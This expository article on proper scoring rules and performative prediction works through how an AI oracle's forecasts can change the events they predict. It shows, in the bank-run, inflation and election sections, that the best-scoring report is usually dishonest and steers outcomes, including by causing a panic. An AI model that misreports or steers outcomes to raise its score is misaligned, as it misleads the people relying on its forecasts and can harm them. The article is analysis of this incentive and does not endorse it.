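# Proper scoring rules and honest reporting when predictions affect outcomes

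## Proper scoring rules and forecasts that change the event

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a forecast by comparing the reported probabilities with what happened. Meteorologists have long graded weather forecasts this way, and the loss function used to train large language models is a scoring rule with its sign flipped. The most useful scoring rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the highest expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe, as long as the forecast doesn't change the chances of the outcomes.

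The condition about fixed chances holds for rain, which forecasts don't affect, but fails for much of what people most want predicted. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the example of a traffic service that predicts a route will be quiet, which leads drivers to switch to that route and fill it. A prediction can also make itself more likely to come true. In their example, a video site shows a clip prominently because its model predicts the visitor will like it, which makes the visitor more likely to watch.

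A performative forecast is a forecast whose publication changes the probability of what it forecasts. For such forecasts, the report with the highest expected score is usually no longer honest, and even defining an honest report takes some care. In the 1950s, economists studied what a true public forecast could look like. Incentives have drawn more attention lately, partly because of AI. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied them with oracles in mind, meaning AI systems that only answer questions or make predictions and do not pursue goals in the world.

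### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

Let p be the probability that a forecaster reports for some event, say rain tomorrow, and let q be the probability she actually believes. The quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 and which often goes by the name Brier score, charges her the squared distance between her report and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Written as a score to maximise, she gets −(1 − p)² if it rains and −p² if it stays dry. Her expected score is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is:

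S(p,q) = −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²

Suppose she believes the chance of rain is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, her expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 0.9 to sound more decisive, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The bolder report lowers her error a little on rainy days but raises it much more on dry ones. Hedging down to 0.5 also gives an expected error of 0.25. In general, if she believes q and reports p, her expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term reflects how uncertain the weather is, and she can't change it. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p = q.

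A scoring rule is proper if S(q,q) ≥ S(p,q) for every belief q and every report p. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q, so that only the honest report maximizes the expected score. The quadratic and logarithmic rules are both strictly proper. The logarithmic rule gives a score of log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it does not. With a belief of 0.7 and natural logarithms, an honest report has an expected score of −0.61 and a report of 0.9 has −0.76. The logarithmic rule penalizes false certainty much more than the quadratic rule does, because a forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens scores minus infinity. With its sign flipped, the logarithmic rule is the training loss for language models.

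Rules that look just as sensible can fail to make honesty the single best report. Suppose the payment is p if it rains and 1 − p if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 expects a payment of 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1, so the forecaster should claim to be certain of rain. Another rule awards one point if the outcome the forecast rated more likely occurs. With the same belief, every report above 0.5 then has an expected score of 0.7. This rule is proper, because honesty is among the best reports, but it isn't strictly proper, because the forecaster has no reason to report 0.7 rather than 0.95.

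### The curve behind every proper rule

All proper rules share one structure, and most later results about performative forecasts rest on it. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest report, as a function of the probability reported. Call it the honest-score curve. For the quadratic rule G(p) = −p(1 − p), a shallow bowl that touches zero at both ends and sinks to −0.25 in the middle. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved a general version of a result that goes back to John McCarthy in 1956 and Leonard Savage in 1971. Apart from some technical conditions about infinite scores, a rule is proper exactly when its expected score has the form

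S(p,q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p)

where G is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards, and g(p) is the slope of G at p. It is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, with no straight stretches.

G is a curve over the interval from 0 to 1, and the right-hand side is the equation of its tangent line at p. Reporting p amounts to choosing this line, and the expected score is the line's height at the true belief q. A convex curve lies on or above all its tangent lines, so no report can have an expected score above G(q). Reporting q honestly gives an expected score of G(q), because the tangent line at q touches the curve there.

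We can check this with the weather example. At the reported p = 0.9, the quadratic rule's curve has height −0.09 and slope 0.8. The tangent there falls by 0.16 to −0.25 at the true belief of 0.7. The curve's height at 0.7 is −0.21, so the penalty for misreporting is 0.04.

The converse also holds, so the theorem covers every proper rule. For a fixed report p, the expected score is a weighted average of two fixed payments, so it is a straight line in q. Under a proper rule, the expected score from honest reporting at each q is the highest value that any of these lines reaches there, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex. Designing a proper scoring rule therefore means choosing a convex curve. With more than two outcomes, p becomes a list of probabilities, the curve becomes a surface, and tangent planes replace tangent lines. The formula keeps the same form, but g(p)(q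 − p) now stands for a sum over the outcomes.

For the usual rules the curve is higher near certainty than in the middle:

| Honest report p | G(p), quadratic rule | G(p), logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.33 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

G is lowest at 0.5 because both rules treat "rain" and "no rain" alike. This means G(p) = G(1 − p), and a strictly convex curve with that symmetry has its lowest point at 0.5. A proper rule need not have its lowest point there. Adding a payment that depends only on the outcome, such as a bonus whenever it rains, tilts the curve but leaves the honest report as the best one. Papers also scale the quadratic rule differently. In the version Oesterheld and colleagues use, the expected score of an honest report on two outcomes ranges from 0.5 to 1. Multiplying a rule by a positive factor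 or adding a constant does not change which report is best.

The difference in height is harmless in ordinary forecasting. A forecaster in a desert will average better scores than an equally honest one on a changeable coast, but neither can change the climate. The difference matters only when forecasters can influence the event's probability, because it then gives them a reason to push that probability towards 0 or 1.

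### McCarthy's assumption and the response function

McCarthy, a computer scientist, came to the subject by imagining a client who pays a weatherman. In a letter to Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the first problem was to motivate the weatherman to report his actual subjective probabilities. The client then takes an action and earns an amount that depends on the action and the weather. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point to assumption (iv) of McCarthy's 1956 paper, which is that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. Most later work adopted this assumption without comment.

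The half about the client who pays for the forecast matters as much as the half about the forecaster. McCarthy's client acts on the forecast, but carrying an umbrella changes how wet he gets and has no effect on the rain. When a health ministry acts on a forecast of an epidemic, its response changes the epidemic, and this is how the forecast affects the event.

To see where the assumption enters the mathematics, look again at the definition of a proper rule. The inequality S(q,q) ≥ S(p,q) compares two reports against the same q. If the report affects the event, there is no longer a single q to hold both reports against. What takes its place is a response function f, the rule that gives the probability of the event after each possible forecast. If the forecaster publishes p, the event has probability f(p), and the expected score becomes

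S(p, f(p)) = G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p)

The report now selects both a tangent line and the point on that line that gives the forecaster's expected score. Properness ranks the available lines at any one point, but it doesn't rank the pairs of lines and points that a performative forecaster chooses between.

Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the expert knows f and the person asking does not. Strictly, f(p) in their model is what the expert believes about the event, given that the expert has published p. If the expert understands the situation well, these beliefs match the actual chances, and it is simpler to speak of chances. If f also depends on circumstances the expert is unsure about, the expert averages over them, and the result depends only on p.

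The influence bound L is the most the outcome probabilities can change per unit change in the forecast. Papers call it the Lipschitz constant of f. If L is 0, f is constant and the forecast has no effect on the outcome, as in McCarthy's setting. If L is 0.5, raising the forecast by ten percentage points changes the event's probability by at most five points.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, offers two simple response functions, in which b is the chance the event would have if nobody published a forecast. In the drift model, the chance moves part of the way towards the forecast: f(p) = αp + (1 − α)b, where α is between 0 and 1 and is also the influence bound. Chan's example is inflation. People who read that prices will rise buy early, and their buying raises prices. In the reversion model, extreme forecasts pull the chance back towards one half: f(p) =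 0.5w + (1 − w)b, with w = 4(p − 0.5)². His example here is an election in which supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win don't bother to vote.

### Forecasts that are true once made

In the election example, suppose the candidate would win with probability 0.8 if nobody published a forecast. In the reversion model, publishing 0.8 keeps some supporters at home and lowers the candidate's chance to 0.69, so anyone who relies on the forecast is wrong by 11 percentage points. An honest forecaster could instead publish 0.734, the only forecast that equals the candidate's chance of winning after it is published.

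A forecast with that property is a fixed point of f, meaning that f(p) = p and the forecast is true once made. A forecast's inaccuracy is the distance between the report p and the resulting probability f(p), which is zero at a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points, or reports very near them, as their standard of honesty. They argue that a reader can act on the reported number as it stands if this distance is zero or small. If nothing limits the distance, the event could be far more or far less likely than reported, and the reader cannot conclude anything from the forecast.

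Chan uses a rival standard, which counts any report other than b, the chance before any forecast, as manipulation. The two standards agree in the drift model, where b is itself a fixed point because a forecast of b leaves the chance unchanged. They differ in the reversion model, as the election shows. Chan's standard has some appeal, since it asks the forecaster to describe the world as it would be if left alone. But a reader who hears 0.8 would need to know f to work out that the true chance is 0.69, and the reader doesn't know f. Silence is also not always the natural baseline. Chan concedes that what counts as manipulation can be less clear than his definition suggests, because an expert whose every possible report shifts the probability cannot avoid influencing the event.

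### When a fixed point exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. He thought any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. Two papers from 1954 gave part of the answer. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt with prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon dealt with elections in which voters flock to the predicted winner or rally to the predicted loser. Both papers distinguish between whether a forecaster can predict correctly in private and whether the prediction can remain correct once published. They concluded that some published prediction will come true if the response to predictions is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never produces a sudden jump in the outcome.

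Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain Simon's argument with a pencil and a square. The forecast p runs along the bottom of the square from 0 to 1, and the resulting probability f(p) runs up the side, also from 0 to 1. The diagonal from bottom left to top right contains every point where forecast and result agree. The curve f starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. A pencil that draws f without leaving the paper must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point f(p) = p. For two outcomes, this is the intermediate value theorem. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to any finite number of outcomes.

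The curve may meet the diagonal more than once, giving several fixed points. If the influence bound L is below 1, there is only one. With two, moving the forecast from one to the other would change the event's chance by exactly the same amount, but when L is below 1, the chance must change by less than the forecast does. Banach's fixed-point theorem also shows that a forecaster can find the fixed point by publishing any number, observing the chance it produces, publishing that, and repeating. Each step is at most L times as long as the one before, so the forecasts converge to the fixed point.

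The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the election example, the slope of f reaches 1.2 in size at the most extreme forecasts, but there is still only one fixed point, because a continuous f that slopes downwards throughout can cross the diagonal only once, however steep it is. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. A forecast addressed to them tends to undermine itself, which corresponds to a downward slope. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. With trackers f slopes upwards, which allows several fixed points.

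Oesterheld and colleagues give a bank run as their example of this. A newspaper's AI system predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run after a forecast of p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term vanishes at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these three forecasts is true if the newspaper prints it. Forecasts between these values are slightly off. Printing 0.3 gives a chance of about 0.25, and printing 0.7 gives about 0.72. The slope of f reaches about 1.25 between 0.1 and 0.9, and a slope above 1 allows f to cross the line f(p) = p more than once.

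If f jumps, it may have no fixed point. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with Covid-19. Suppose the authorities impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above one half, and suppose the outbreak happens only if there is no distancing, and always happens then. A forecast of one half or lower then makes an outbreak certain, so f(p) is 1, and a higher forecast prevents it, so f(p) is 0. In Simon's square, the graph runs along the top edge to the middle, then jumps over the diagonal to the bottom edge and continues there. Every probability the forecaster could publish is therefore wrong. This is called the prophet's dilemma, and one way to avoid it is to publish separate probabilities of an outbreak with and without distancing.

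According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), the result of the 1954 papers has survived several attacks on its logic and mathematics, but some authors, including Henshel (1995), hold that continuous reaction functions, which have no jumps, misrepresent social life and that the theorem therefore rarely applies. This objection is weaker for forecasts that are themselves probabilities, because uncertainty smooths out jumps. Suppose the Covid forecaster does not know the authorities' exact threshold and thinks it equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Averaged over that uncertainty, f falls steadily from 1 to 0 across the range and crosses the diagonal at 0.5, so a forecast of 0.5 is now honest. This fixed point exists only because the forecaster doesn't know the threshold, and a forecaster who had learned it would face the dilemma again.

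Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data.

Even when a fixed point exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the forecast. In their model, each degree of belief gives a different f and a different fixed point, so a forecaster who misjudges the public's trust publishes the wrong number. In Chan's drift model, every α below 1 gives the same fixed point, b. If b is 0.2, a forecaster who wrongly assumes the public is ignoring the forecasts still happens to publish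 the honest answer, 0.2. But in the election model, a forecaster who overlooks the forecast's effect publishes 0.8 and is wrong by eleven points.

### What the standard leaves out

A fixed point is an accurate forecast, but as Boeken and colleagues point out, a correct forecast need not come with a desirable outcome. In the bank example, 0.9 is an honest forecast, and when the newspaper prints it, depositors panic and the bank suffers a run nine times in ten. In the Covid example with the uncertain threshold, an outbreak follows the honest forecast of 0.5 half the time, while a false forecast of 0.9 would have prevented it altogether. Whether a forecaster should ever publish a false but useful forecast is a question about ethics and trust that the mathematics of scoring rules doesn't settle.

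The standard is weakest where there are many fixed points. In the limiting case of the drift model, where α = 1, f(p) = p for every p, so any forecast becomes true once it is published. Requiring honesty then rules out no forecast, even though the forecaster has complete control over the event. The bank example is a milder case, in which an expert who publishes 0.1 and one who publishes 0.9 are equally truthful, although one of them has very probably caused a bank run.

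A track record would not show that 0.1 would have been just as true a forecast. If the newspaper's system printed 0.9 in a hundred such cases, about ninety banks would suffer runs, and the forecasts would look perfectly calibrated. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare self-confirming predictions like these to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

Oesterheld and colleagues accept these limits. They write that a very capable oracle would ideally ignore how its answers influence the world and, failing that, would choose good fixed points over bad ones. They defend the standard on the narrower ground that if a system reliably reports fixed points, people can try to consult it only on questions that have a single, desirable fixed point. But whoever chooses the questions would have to identify them without knowing f, which is unknown by assumption. The scoring rule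 doesn't separate desirable fixed points from undesirable ones either. At a fixed point f(p) − p is zero, so the expected score is G(p), and under the quadratic rule the calm forecast of 0.1 and the ruinous forecast of 0.9 both have an expected score of −0.09.

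## Why scoring rewards forecasts that make the event more predictable

A forecaster who can't influence an event can raise her expected score only by reporting a probability closer to the true one. A performative forecaster, whose report changes the event's probability, can also raise her score by making the event more predictable, because the common scoring rules give higher scores, on average, for events that are nearly certain than for events that could go either way. The report with the highest expected score therefore usually gives up some accuracy to make the event more predictable.

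### Inaccuracy and unpredictability

The weather forecaster's expected squared error was q(1 − q) + (p − q)². A performative forecast has the same error with f(p) in place of q:

expected squared error = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The part (p − f(p))² is the square of the inaccuracy. The part f(p)(1 − f(p)) is the variance of the outcome, which measures how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 when the event is as likely as not, 0.09 when its chance is 0.9, and zero when the event is certain or impossible. A weather forecaster can change only the first part, but a performative forecaster can change both.

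Every proper rule has a split of this kind. Boeken and colleagues write the expected loss as a divergence, which measures how far the forecast is from the probabilities it brings about, plus an entropy, which measures how uncertain the outcome then is. In terms of the honest-score curve G, the expected score is

S(p, f(p)) = G(f(p)) − (gap between the curve and the tangent line at p, measured at f(p))

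The gap is the divergence, which is zero for an honest report. When the event's chance is fixed, a forecaster can only close the gap. A performative forecaster can also move along the curve to a higher point, and she will accept some gap if the move adds more to her expected score than the gap subtracts.

A small exaggeration nearly always improves the forecaster's expected score. Suppose an event has a chance of 0.7 when the forecast is 0.7, and each point added to the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the chance. The honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.21. If the forecaster reports 0.71 instead, the chance becomes 0.702, so she is off by 0.008, which adds 0.000064 to the expected error. But the event also becomes more predictable, which reduces the expected error by 0.0008, more than twelve times as much. If she reports 0.8, the reduction grows about tenfold, to 0.0084,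 but the penalty for inaccuracy grows a hundredfold, to 0.0064. The penalty is tiny near the honest report because it grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the gain from influence is roughly proportional to the exaggeration.

### The condition for the best report

To find where the exaggeration stops, differentiate the expected score, G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p), with respect to p, assuming that f and g are smooth. The product rule gives g(p) + g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)(f′(p) − 1). The two bare copies of g(p) cancel, which leaves

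g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p)

If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, this slope must be zero there, so

p − f(p) = f′(p) g(p) / g′(p)

The left side is the signed inaccuracy, which is positive when the forecaster overstates the chance. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the same condition for any number of outcomes, with matrices in place of the derivatives.

On the right, f′(p) is the forecaster's influence at p, or how much the event's probability changes for a small change in the forecast. If this influence is zero, the best report is accurate.

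A forecaster who reports p scores G(p) + g(p)(1 − p) if the event happens and G(p) − g(p)p if it doesn't. The difference is the slope g(p), which is her stake in the event. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who reports 0.7 scores −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't, so she scores 0.4 higher if it happens. If she reports 0.9, she scores 0.8 higher. She has no stake only when she reports 0.5. Having a stake is harmless when she forecasts rain, because she can't affect whether it rains.

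The last term, g′(p), is the curvature of G, which sets how fast the penalty for misreporting grows. It is 2 everywhere under the quadratic rule. Under the logarithmic rule it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at one half and about 11 at 0.9. The gap between the report and the truth grows with the ratio of the stake to the curvature.

The condition balances two effects of raising the forecast p slightly. If the event's chance stayed fixed, a forecaster who already overstates it would lose g′(p)(p − f(p)) in expected score per unit increase in p. But the chance also changes by f′(p) per unit increase, and each unit of that change adds g(p) to her expected score. She stops raising the forecast where the loss equals the gain, g(p)f′(p).

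An honest report has p − f(p) = 0, so it can meet the condition only if the forecaster's influence or her stake is zero at that point. For rules that treat the two outcomes alike, her stake is zero only when her forecast is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such cases are exceptional.

The direction of the error depends on the signs of the stake and of the forecast's effect on the event's chance. If the rule treats both outcomes alike and the report is above one half, the stake is positive. The report then overstates the event's chance if that chance rises with the forecast, and understates it if the chance falls. When the report is below one half, the stake is negative and both errors reverse direction.

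A report that meets the condition is only a candidate for the best report, so the forecaster must still compare it with reports of 0 and 1. Suppose f(p) = 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5). The honest report of 0.5 meets the condition because the stake there is zero, but it is the worst report she could make, with an expected squared error of 0.25. If she reports 1 instead, the event's chance rises to 0.9 and her expected squared error falls to 0.1.

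### Drift and exaggeration

Chan's drift model, in which the chance moves part of the way towards the forecast, is simple enough to solve completely under the quadratic rule. Let the event be that inflation exceeds 3 percent next year, and suppose it has a chance of 0.7 if nobody publishes a forecast. Write a for the share of the way that the chance moves:

f(p) = 0.7 + a(p − 0.7)

The only fixed point is 0.7, whatever the value of a below 1. The influence f′(p) is a, and g(p)/g′(p) is (2p − 1)/2, or p − 0.5. The condition becomes

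(1 − a)(p − 0.7) = a(p − 0.5)

and solving for p gives

p = 0.7 + 0.2a/(1 − 2a)

as long as a is below one half and the result does not exceed 1. When the formula gives more than 1, or when a is one half or above, the best report is 1. The resulting forecasts look like this:

| Influence a | Best report | True chance | Inaccuracy squared | Unpredictability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
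| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.7025 | 0.0005 | 0.2090 | 0.2095 |
| 0.2 | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.0028 | 0.2045 | 0.2073 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.0110 | 0.1900 | 0.2010 |
| 0.375 | 1 | 0.8125 | 0.0352 | 0.1523 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.0225 | 0.1275 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.0036 | 0.0564 | 0.06 |

An honest forecaster would report 0.7 in every row and have an expected error of 0.21.

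The distortion grows faster than the influence. When the influence a doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the exaggeration beyond 0.7 more than doubles, from 2.5 points to 6.7. At 0.3 it is 15 points. This happens because the further a report is from one half, the more the forecaster gains if the event goes her way, and the more a further push is worth. At a = 0.375, raising the forecast by ten points raises the true chance by less than four, yet the report that scores highest in expectation is that high inflation is certain, even though it then fails to occur almost one time in five.

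Beyond that value the report can't become more extreme, so further influence only moves the actual probability closer to it. The inaccuracy shrinks from 19 points at a = 0.375 to 6 points at a = 0.8. Someone who checked forecasts only against outcomes would rate the more influential forecaster higher, even though she moved the chance of high inflation by 24 points and the other forecaster moved it by 11.

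The same calculation works for any starting chance b. When a is below one half, the best report is b + a(b − 0.5)/(1 − 2a), limited to the range 0 to 1. Chan derives this formula with an extra term for the penalty for failing an audit, which is zero here. The forecaster overstates if b is above one half and understates if b is below one half. If b is exactly one half, she reports honestly as long as a is below one half. For example, if b = 0.3 and a = 0.3, she forecasts 0.15, and the event's true chance becomes 0.255.

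Under the logarithmic rule, the forecaster exaggerates in the same direction as under the quadratic rule, but by less. For b = 0.7 and a = 0.2, the best report is about 0.752, with a true chance of 0.710, compared with 0.767 and 0.713 under the quadratic rule. The two rules differ more at a = 0.375, where a forecaster under the logarithmic rule reports about 0.834 with a true chance of 0.750, and never claims certainty.

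### Reversion and understatement

The same incentive leads to the opposite error when extreme forecasts push the chance back towards one half. In the election example, where the candidate's chance without a forecast is 0.8, the response function is

f(p) = 0.8 − 1.2(p − 0.5)²

and its slope is −2.4(p − 0.5), which is negative for every forecast above one half. The quadratic rule's condition is then

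p − f(p) = −2.4(p − 0.5)²

with the solution p = 0.681. The candidate's true chance after that forecast is 0.760, so the forecaster understates it by about eight points.

She wants the same thing as the inflation forecaster, an event further from one half. But here she gets it by making the race look closer than it is, so that the favourite's supporters turn out to vote:

| Forecast | Candidate's true chance | Expected squared error |
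|---|---|---|
| 0.681, the best-scoring report | 0.760 | 0.188 |
| 0.734, the fixed point | 0.734 | 0.195 |
| 0.8, the chance with no forecast | 0.692 | 0.225 |

Chan plots the best forecasts for the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules (the last is another common strictly proper rule) and finds this reversal between the two models. Forecasters shift their forecasts away from one half under drift and towards it under reversion.

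Chan also proves that in both models, under any strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike, reporting b never gives the highest expected score unless b is 0, 0.5 or 1. In the drift model b is the fixed point, so the result shows that some other report has a higher expected score than the honest one. In the reversion model b is honest only by Chan's own standard, so an incentive to avoid reporting it could in principle be an incentive to be accurate. The table rules this out for the quadratic rule, because moving from b to the best report, 0.681, goes past the accurate forecast of 0.734.

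### Learning and steering

Machine learning researchers Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the same phenomenon differently. They write that there are "two ways to be good at prediction" once predictions affect what they predict. A forecaster can learn, by fitting existing conditions, or steer, by moving people towards conditions in which her errors are smaller. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write a model's expected loss after deployment as its loss under current conditions plus the change in that loss as conditions respond.

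Suppose the inflation forecaster has a = 0.3 and current conditions imply a chance of 0.7. If she reported 0.85 and this didn't affect the chance, her expected squared error would be 0.2325, which is 0.0225 worse than with an honest report. But her report raises the chance to 0.745, which lowers her expected error by 0.0315. Her expected error is therefore 0.009 lower than if she had reported honestly.

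This split compares the forecast with the event's chance before the forecast was made, so its figures depend on which starting conditions one picks. In the split into inaccuracy and unpredictability, inaccuracy compares the forecast with the chance it produces, which is the number a reader needs.

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) applies the idea to digital platforms. A firm that accounts for the effects of its predictions when optimising them always does at least as well as one that only fits existing data, because it can also steer people towards more predictable behaviour. The advantage depends on how much power the firm has over the people it makes predictions about. A firm that maximised something other than accuracy would steer people towards whatever served that aim.

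*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example of how much a forecaster can improve a score by steering the event. If the forecast is p, the event's probability is p + 0.01 when p is at most one half, and p − 0.01 when p is above one half. Every forecast is therefore wrong by exactly 0.01, and forecasts differ only in how unpredictable they make the event. A forecast of one half has an expected squared error of 0.25, while a forecast of 0 or 1 has an expected squared error of 0.01.

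No single forecast in this example is a fixed point, because f jumps over the diagonal. A forecaster can still match the outcomes on average by tossing a coin to choose between one half and a number very slightly above it, since one of these forecasts is a point too low and the other about a point too high. Perdomo shows that tests which compare forecasts with outcomes can't distinguish her forecasts from a perfect predictor's, provided the test results don't change sharply when the forecast changes slightly. Yet her expected squared error is nearly the worst of any forecaster in this example, and her forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes.

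Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to actively steer outcomes as well as forecast them accurately. Oesterheld and colleagues use similar arithmetic but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They regard an incentive to make outcomes less uncertain as undesirable, even in an expert whose predictions are otherwise roughly accurate.

The disagreement is about the purpose of the squared error. Perdomo takes predictive accuracy as the goal for the sake of argument, and says that a broader view of prediction's purpose might call for a different loss function. Someone who pays for forecasts to learn something uses the squared error only to get honest forecasts, so a forecaster who lowers it by influencing the event hasn't given her what she asked for. In Perdomo's example, forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same expected error, but they lead to very different economic outcomes if the event is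 a recession.

### More predictable, or just more likely

Hudson (2024) argues in *Joint Scoring Rules* that strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the outcome's probabilities are more extreme, so a performative forecaster gains by making the outcome more predictable. Hudson warns that this incentive could have bad effects on inflation, crime and health care, among other things. The claim about scores holds for the quadratic and logarithmic rules, whose expected-score curves rise towards both ends, but not for every strictly proper rule. A strictly convex curve has to be higher on at least one end than in the middle, but it need not be higher on both.

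Suppose the person asking adds a bonus of one point to the quadratic rule whenever the event happens. The rule remains strictly proper, but the honest-score curve is now G(p) = p², which increases as p goes from 0 to 1. A performative forecaster under this rule always wants the event to be more likely, even when that makes it harder to predict.

In the drift model with a starting chance of 0.2 and a = 0.2, the best report under the plain quadratic rule is 0.1, which lowers the true chance to 0.18. With the bonus, the best report is about 0.267, which raises the true chance to 0.213. Unpredictability rises from 0.16 to 0.168, but the forecaster still gains because the bonus has become more likely. Strictly speaking, then, a proper rule rewards moving the event's chance to a point where G is higher. Under the usual rules, this makes the event more predictable because G is lowest at one half.

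### Which true forecast scores best

When f has several fixed points, the forecaster has an incentive to choose between them even if she makes only true forecasts. The expected score of a true forecast p is G(p), so she does better on average at fixed points where G is higher.

Convexity settles part of this ranking without any knowledge of f. Suppose r is a fixed point that lies between two others, l and h. Then r is a mixture of them, meaning a weighted average r = cl + (1 − c)h with c strictly between 0 and 1. Under a strictly proper rule G is strictly convex, which means that

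G(r) < cG(l) + (1 − c)G(h)

The right-hand side is an average of G(l) and G(h), so it can't exceed the larger of the two. At least one of l and h has a higher expected score than r, so r can't be the best-scoring fixed point. With two outcomes, the best-scoring fixed point must be either the lowest or the highest. If the rule treats the outcomes alike, it is whichever of these is further from one half.

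Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any number of outcomes, a fixed point that is a mixture of other fixed points never has the highest expected score, so the best ones are at the corners of the set. Suppose an election has three candidates and four forecasts would come true if published. Three of them give one candidate a chance of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, with a different favourite each time, and the fourth gives everyone one third. The even forecast is the average of the other three. Its expected squared error, summed over the three candidates, is 0.67, compared with 0.56 for each of the others. A forecaster who wants a high score will therefore publish one of the lopsided forecasts, which will make the candidate it names the favourite. Since the three lopsided forecasts tie, the scoring rule doesn't determine which candidate that will be.

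This result applies only to comparisons among true forecasts. The best-scoring fixed point is usually not the best report overall.

### The bank run

The newspaper's forecast of a bank run, which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, illustrates both problems at once. Under the quadratic rule the middle one loses to both of the others, as the convexity argument requires. The forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 tie, but the tie lasts only as long as the forecaster is limited to honest reports:

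| Forecast of a run | True chance | Inaccuracy squared | Unpredictability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.0066 | 0.0744 | 0.081 |
| 0.031 | 0.082 | 0.0026 | 0.0754 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.0029 | 0.0511 | 0.054 |

Forecasting a run with certainty gives the forecaster the lowest expected error of any report. Among forecasts that don't lead to a panic, the lowest expected error is 0.078, at a forecast of 0.031. The scoring rule therefore breaks the tie in favour of the panic by a wide margin.

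The optimum condition explains why. The forecaster's stake and the curvature each have the same size at 0.1 as at 0.9, but her influence is greater at 0.9. The slope of f there is 0.64, so raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the chance of a run by about 0.64 points. At 0.1 the slope is 0.4, so lowering the forecast by one point lowers the chance by only about 0.4 points. Because depositors in this example respond more when an alarming forecast rises than when a calm one falls, the forecaster can make a panic more predictable than she can make calm.

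The logarithmic rule still favors a forecast that makes the bank likely to fail. It rules out reporting certainty, but the best report is about 0.973, which makes the true chance of failure 0.937. The best low report, about 0.054, has a lower expected score (−0.30 against −0.25).

After the announcement of a certain run, the bank's chance of a run is 0.946, though an equally well-informed forecaster could have announced 0.1 and been exactly right. Inaccuracy alone makes this failure look small, because believing the announcement leaves a reader wrong by only 5.4 percentage points, less than the error in the election example.

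The person asking could break the tie the other way by subtracting one point from the forecaster's score whenever a run occurs. The best report is then a calm one, but it still isn't honest, because the forecaster reports a chance of about 0.02 when the true chance is 0.08. The person asking also has to decide beforehand which outcome she prefers, which is easy for a bank run but much harder for an election or an exchange rate, where readers want different things.

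## How common and how large the misreporting is

The inflation, election and bank examples each rest on a particular response function, so they could be unusual. Chan's results also cover only two families of response functions. Oesterheld and colleagues studied the problem more generally. They looked for a strictly proper rule that avoids it, asked how often an honest report is the best one, and worked out limits on how far off the best report can be.

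### No strictly proper rule is immune

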